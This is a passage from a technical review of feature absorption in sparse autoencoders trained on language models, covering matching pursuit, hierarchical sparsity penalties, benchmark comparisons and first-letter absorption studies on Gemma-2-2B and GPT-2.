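In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replace the encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. It selects the latent whose decoder vector best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. After each step, the remainder is orthogonal to the vector just used. They argue that this suits hierarchies, where parent and child directions tend to be orthogonal but siblings may overlap.

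The test data had 20 features, including 11 parents, three of which had three children each. When siblings overlapped only slightly, ordinary and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept parents and children separate, but its latents for siblings had negative similarities that the true features lacked. Only matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the relations between siblings, but it also degraded when siblings overlapped strongly.

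Hedging may explain the negative similarities. If the parent's decoder vector contains a small amount α of each child, a child's latent has to subtract what the parent adds for its siblings. Its decoder vector therefore has a component of about −α along each sibling, and the cosine between two siblings' decoder vectors is about −2α.

The success of matching pursuit is harder to explain, because the algorithm does not remove the incentive to absorb. As in the earlier TopK example with k = 1, choosing the best match selects the right latent of the absorbed dictionary on both "snake" and "short" without an inhibitory weight. The absorbed dictionary therefore needs one step on each input, while the intended dictionary needs two on "short". When the number of steps is tightly limited, absorption still lowers the error. The good result on 20 features probably depends on the training process or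 on having enough steps, and may not carry over to larger problems.

### Penalties that follow the hierarchy

Another approach is to use a sparsity penalty that increases little or not at all when the parent's latent is active along with the child's. Jenatton and colleagues developed such penalties in 2011 for hierarchical sparse coding. The latents form a tree fixed in advance, and each latent is grouped with all its descendants. The penalty measures the size of each group's activations and adds up the results. For one parent and one child, the groups are {child} and {parent, child}, so an active child increases the penalty through both groups.

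The measure of size matters. The table compares the penalties on "short", with unit-norm decoder vectors.

| Penalty | Intended dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain L1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Length of each group's activation vector | 2.41 | 2.83 |
| Largest activation in each group | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Number of groups with an active latent | 2 | 2 |

All the group penalties remove the advantage of full absorption. The length-based penalty still favors partial absorption, because it falls from 2.41 to 2.30 when the child's latent takes over about 31% of the parent. When both features have strength 1, any absorption raises the penalty based on the largest activation, so this penalty favors the intended dictionary throughout. If the parent is stronger than the child, however, absorption lowers this penalty until the two activations are equal. Counting active groups gives the intended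 and absorbed dictionaries the same penalty, so other factors would determine which one training produces.

These penalties require the designer to choose a tree before training starts. The designer does not have to know where each concept belongs, because training can arrange the dictionary to fit the tree. But the tree's number of levels and branches may not match the network's hierarchy.

### Comparisons on synthetic data with known features

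SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with 16,384 known features, can also be used to compare several of these designs at a larger scale. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the F1 score and the average cosine similarity between each decoder vector and the feature it matches best.

Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both measures, with the highest F1 score at about 0.88, although their reconstruction was relatively poor. Their scores dropped at the lowest L0, apparently because many latents almost never fired. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal in the middle.

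Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction, but its latents matched the features poorly, the reverse of its result on 20 features. The number of overlapping features seems to be the reason. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more variance, but its latents matched the features less well. They conclude that the flexible encoder uses accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction.

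The ranking held with a deeper hierarchy and when the features' correlations, firing rates and strengths were varied. One exception was that the plain L1 autoencoder had the best decoder vectors when feature strengths varied widely.

The data make absorption hard to prevent. A child feature's strength rises and falls with its parent's, so their ratio stays fairly stable and a single latent can represent both with little error. Sibling features also never occur together, so several children can absorb the same parent without counting it twice.

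The benchmark may also overstate how well Matryoshka training works. Its trees have 128 roots, 512 features at the second level and 2,048 at the third, and the nested subsets contain 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The version with a deeper hierarchy also has 128 roots. In a language model, nobody knows where the boundaries between levels should be, and poorly chosen subset sizes would leave some parents at the same level as their children.

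## Absorption in autoencoders trained on language models

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so tests of the argument that sparsity penalties cause absorption are less direct on real autoencoders than on toy data. Most of these tests use first-letter features, because a word's spelling shows whether the latent for its first letter should have fired. The results largely match the argument's predictions, but one large study concludes from similar data that absorption does not involve a hierarchy.

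### Latents 6510 and 1085

Chanin and colleagues found their main example in a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" detector. It classifies tokens by that property with an F1 score of 0.81, and in a sample prompt it fires on every S word except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "short" and "SHORT", fires there instead.

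If latent 1085 has absorbed the parent, it should supply the missing "starts with S" direction. A latent's contribution along a direction is its activation multiplied by the cosine between its decoder vector and that direction. Using a probe to estimate the direction, Chanin and colleagues found a cosine of 0.12 for latent 1085, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510, which must therefore be about 0.6. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly. (Latent 6510 is off on "short", so the comparison is presumably with its activation on other S words.) Taking latent 6510's activation as the unit, the contributions are:

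latent 6510 on another S word: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

latent 1085 on "short": 5 × 0.12 = 0.6

The low cosine is expected from the earlier calculation for unequal strengths. If the rest of latent 1085's decoder vector is orthogonal to the "starts with S" direction, that part is about 8.3 times as long as the "starts with S" part. Taking the length of the "starts with S" part as 1, two separate latents would have an L1 penalty of 9.3 and a single aligned latent would have a penalty of 8.3, so absorption avoids nearly all of the penalty that the parent's latent would add. This autoencoder, however, uses JumpReLU and an L0 penalty, under which absorption reduces the number of active latents by one whatever the ratio of the lengths.

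Chanin and colleagues also set individual latents to zero to check that the model uses this contribution. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, followed by "short", and measured how much higher it scored the letter S than the other letters on average. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the latent no longer had a significant effect, so its influence on spelling came from its "starts with S" component.

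The second ablation also supports treating "starts with S" as one feature present on all S words, because the model reads the first letter of "short" from the same direction that marks other S words. The activations alone cannot settle this. Since "short" always starts with S, the S component could instead be part of the "short" feature itself, in which case latent 1085 would be correct.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter the model reported by switching off the original letter's main latent and activating another letter's. On average this worked best in the narrower autoencoders and at an L0 between 75 and 150, but it worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce such failures, because switching off a latent that is already inactive changes nothing, but the researchers did not check whether the unaffected tokens were the absorbed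 ones.

### Sparsity, width and training method

The absorption rates below come from strict scores, which count a token only if all of the letter's main latents are inactive. Chanin and colleagues test whether another latent has taken over by switching latents off, while *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* requires another latent to contribute at least 40% of the probe's direction.

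Chanin and colleagues applied their score to the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption was more common in wider autoencoders and in sparser ones. It varied greatly between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. They could measure it only up to layer 17, because by about layer 18 the model has copied the letter to the position where it produces its answer, so changes at the original word have little effect. They also found absorption in L1 autoencoders that they trained on the small language models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK autoencoders that they trained on Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption therefore occurs under all three common ways of enforcing sparsity.

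*A Geometric View* gives more exact figures for 36 ReLU and TopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The inputs were all 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters. The table shows five of the autoencoders. A "child latent" here is any latent, other than the letter's main ones, with at least half of its tokens starting with that letter.

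| Autoencoder | L0 | Letter tokens absorbed | Parent's latent fires when a child latent does | Share of the parent latent's tokens that start with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents | 40 | 4% | 65% | 58% |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 40 | 41% | 41% | 80% |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 160 | 3% | 91% | 42% |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0% | 99% | 16% |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents | 187 | 12% | 65% | 56% |

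The sparsity penalty argument also explains the effect of width. Absorption can stop a parent latent from firing on "short" only if the dictionary has a latent for "short", and wider dictionaries have room for more such words. Mutually exclusive children can all absorb the same parent, and each adds to the tokens on which the parent fails to fire. In the TopK autoencoder with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and the top 26 accounted for half of its absorbed tokens. Most represented words or word stems.

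Sparsity also has the predicted effect in TopK autoencoders, where a looser cap on active latents weakens the incentive to absorb. Averaged over letters, absorption was between 22% and 32% in the widest TopK autoencoders at an L0 of 20 to 40, and at most 2.4% in every TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 160 or more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that decoder vectors for the same language model began to mix below a similar L0, about 200. But raising L0 can also make latents less specific. At an L0 of 640, the average letter's main latent fires on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters, so it has no gaps only because it is no longer specific to its letter.

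In the simplest version of the argument, with strict implication and fixed strengths, full absorption has the lowest loss under an L1 penalty for every positive λ, so sparsity should have no effect on the amount of absorption. The amount depends on λ only if the implication has exceptions or the strengths vary. A trend with sparsity therefore suggests that at least one of these holds in language models.

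The ReLU autoencoders' absorption score, averaged over letters, never exceeded 7.8%. This does not mean that an L1 penalty is safer, because the score does not count the partial absorption that this penalty encourages. The sparsest ReLU autoencoders also had no adequate letter latents, and a letter without a parent latent cannot show this kind of absorption.

The TopK results also give evidence about what stops the parent's latent from firing. In the earlier example with k = 1, the selection step kept it from firing without any inhibitory encoder weight. *A Geometric View* examined tokens on which a child latent fired and the parent's did not. At k = 20, the parent's latent had a positive value before selection on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. At k = 80 and above, however, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, far below the cut-off. Competition from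 a single child latent cannot explain such a low rank. Either the encoder has learned to respond weakly to these tokens, or the model encodes the letter weakly there.

The encoder vectors of parent and child latents were nearly orthogonal. This is compatible with the inhibitory weight in the two-feature example, which was large because both features had the same strength. If the child is 8.3 times as strong as the parent, as the figures for latent 1085 imply, a child component of only −1/8.3 in the parent's encoder vector is enough to cancel the parent latent's response. The cosine between the two encoder vectors is then about −0.12.

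### Strict hierarchies in a GPT-2 autoencoder

The first-letter results depend on a concept that the researchers chose in advance. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, tested a prediction that needs no labels. The condition on pairs of latents described earlier implies that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a latent that fires only when another latent is active. A well-trained autoencoder should therefore have no such strictly nested pairs, even if the language model's features form hierarchies.

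Dorrell tested the condition on an L1 autoencoder with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The test used 65,024 tokens of the web text on which the autoencoder was trained. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and still none violated it.

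Dorrell notes that the test is easy to pass, because one token with the child active and the parent off can be enough. If the decoder vectors are orthogonal, the child's activation on that token only has to reach its average over all tokens, including those where it is zero. For a child that fires on 0.5% of tokens, this average is 1/200 of its typical activation when it fires, so one weak firing without the parent, out of about 325 firings, is enough. The cutoffs also exclude the latents most relevant to the first-letter results, because a single word like "short" makes up much less than 0.2% of ordinary text.

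To show that the condition can fail, Dorrell applied the same autoencoder to activations it was not trained on. The table gives the number of violating pairs for activations from other layers. All of these pairs were strict hierarchies.

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 (training layer) | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating pairs | 146 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

French, German and programming code also produced violations, while English Wikipedia and two other collections of mostly English text did not. Most of these nested pairs do not reflect hierarchies of concepts. One latent that responds to foreign words in English text fired almost continuously on French, so it was active every time a latent for "as" and "like" fired, though the two rarely overlapped in English. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces was active whenever a latent that had responded to islands and beaches fired.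 At layer 6, a single latent that fired on all of the first 40 tokens of each text was the parent in 18 of the 22 pairs.

These violations make it less likely that the autoencoder passed the test on its training data merely because the test is lenient. They do not show that absorption removed the nested pairs, because the same result would follow if most implications between GPT-2's features had a few exceptions, or if the encoder occasionally misfired. A Matryoshka autoencoder trained on the same activations would make a better comparison, because its objective rewards keeping the parent's latent on. If nested pairs appeared there but not in the ordinary autoencoder, that would suggest that the objective caused the difference.

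### Absorbing latents that are not children

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* directly challenges the role of hierarchy with its finding, mentioned earlier, that absorbing latents are not children of the latents they replace. It identified 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 of its 36 autoencoders. Each supplied a letter's direction in place of the letter's main latents on at least three test tokens. None lay below the parent's latent, and in 99.99% of cases neither latent lay below the other. The paper concludes that absorption is an overlap between two incomparable concepts.

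The conclusion depends on the definition of "below". One latent lies below another if at least 70% of the tokens that activate it also activate the other. Absorption changes which tokens activate a latent, for example when "short" strictly implies "starts with S".

| Dictionary | Share of the "short" latent's tokens that also activate the "starts with S" latent | Below its parent? |
|---|---|---|
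| Intended | 100% | yes |
| Fully absorbed | 0% | no |

A perfect hierarchy of features therefore fails the test once absorption is complete. The sparsity-penalty argument predicts the paper's main finding, so the finding is not evidence against it. Absorption does not guarantee this result, since a latent that fired on hundreds of tokens and absorbed the parent on only three could still have been placed below it in the hierarchy. But a latent fails if the parent's latent does not fire on more than 30% of the tokens where the first latent fires.

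The paper also reports that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire do not start with the letter, which is harder to reconcile with strict implication. If every absorbing latent represented a true child of "starts with S", nearly all of its tokens would start with S. This comparison uses the spelling of the tokens, so the parent latent's failure to fire cannot affect it.

The main latent for S missed 682 test tokens that start with S. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, including 306 absorbed by the "st" latent alone. The "st" latent fired on 4,379 tokens, only 56% of which start with S. Many absorbing latents also combine a word with its translations, such as "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor", which do not all start with the same letter.

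So many exceptions should make absorption costly. Suppose the parent has strength a, the child is much stronger, and a share e of the child's occurrences lack the parent. If the parent's latent is off whenever the child's latent fires, the best the child's latent can do is add (1 − e)a of the parent's direction every time. Averaged over the child's occurrences, the squared error is e(1 − e)a². The intended dictionary avoids this error but uses an extra latent on a share 1 − e of those occurrences, at a cost of λ each. Under an L0 penalty, absorption therefore has the lower loss only if

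λ > e·a²

Absorption requires a sparsity penalty λ of at least 0.05a² with 5% exceptions, and at least 0.5a² with 50%. Once λ exceeds a², firing a separate latent for the parent adds more to the loss than leaving the parent out. Absorption with 50% exceptions is therefore possible only when λ is between 0.5a² and a², a fairly narrow range, and the child's latent should then supply about half of the parent's direction.

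There may be fewer exceptions than the spelling suggests, because the model's feature may not match the human label. The main latents for most letters respond to something like "the letter near the start". They fire on 25–90% of tokens with the letter in second but not first place, and on 3–27% of tokens with it in neither place. The paper's examples of "st" tokens that don't start with "s" are "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController", which all have an "s" in second or third place. If the model's feature is present on such tokens, it is correct for the "st" latent to include it.

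The size of the latent's contribution fits this explanation. With 44% exceptions, the formula predicts that the "st" latent supplies a little over half of the letter's direction. On the eight absorbed tokens the paper lists, it supplied 1.14 to 2.05 times as much of it as the model's activation contained. However, the list is in descending order and probably shows the highest values.

A direct test would measure how much of the parent's direction the model's activations contain on an absorbing latent's remaining tokens. If the direction is present, the network's features may form a hierarchy that the first-letter label obscures. If it is absent, the concepts overlap without forming a hierarchy, and absorption increases sparsity but introduces an error on those tokens. Pressure for sparsity would drive absorption in both cases, but the second would show that absorption doesn't require a hierarchy.

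A second test is to relax the cap, which should reveal any hierarchy that absorption had hidden. In the TopK autoencoders with 65,000 latents, when a child latent fires, the parent's latent also fires with probability 0.41 at an L0 of 40 and 0.91 at an L0 of 160. *A Geometric View* describes absorption and nesting as the same relation at different levels of sparsity, which seems inconsistent with its claim that the two concepts are incomparable. The comparison between L0 levels is limited because the autoencoders were trained separately, so their child latents differ. Also, at an L0 of 160, more than half of the tokens on which the parent's latent fires don't start with the letter, and a latent that fires on more tokens overlaps more with other latents for that reason alone.

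### Misses that are not absorption

If a letter's main latent fails to fire on a token, that alone is not enough to show absorption. Across the 36 autoencoders, the share of a letter's tokens that its main latents miss has a correlation of only 0.15 with the absorption rate. The correlation rises to 0.95 when the share includes only misses on which another latent associated with the letter fires.

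Weak encoding is one of the other causes of missed words. The letter latents often miss Indonesian verbs with the prefixes "ber-" and "me-". Of the missed verbs that the probe still classified correctly, other latents absorbed only 1 of 84 with "ber-" and 6 of 243 with "me-". The model seems to represent the first letter of these words too faintly for any latent to pick it up. This would explain the misses without the sparsity penalty moving the letter's direction into other latents, and changing the autoencoder's objective might not fix them.

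In other cases, the autoencoder never learned a good latent for the letter. In ReLU autoencoders with an L0 below about 50, a letter's main latents fired on only 9–70% of its tokens, and no other latent supplied the letter's direction on the remaining tokens. A latent can also fail to match its label because the autoencoder is too narrow, which is called hedging, or because the model uses a different concept from the human one, such as "the letter near the start".

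The share of missed tokens that absorption accounts for varies with the autoencoder. For the smallest latent that covers at least 70% of a letter, it is only 19% overall. In the TopK autoencoders with at least 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80 or less, where the incentive to absorb is strong, absorption accounts for 50–71% of the main latents' misses. Both figures exclude partial absorption.
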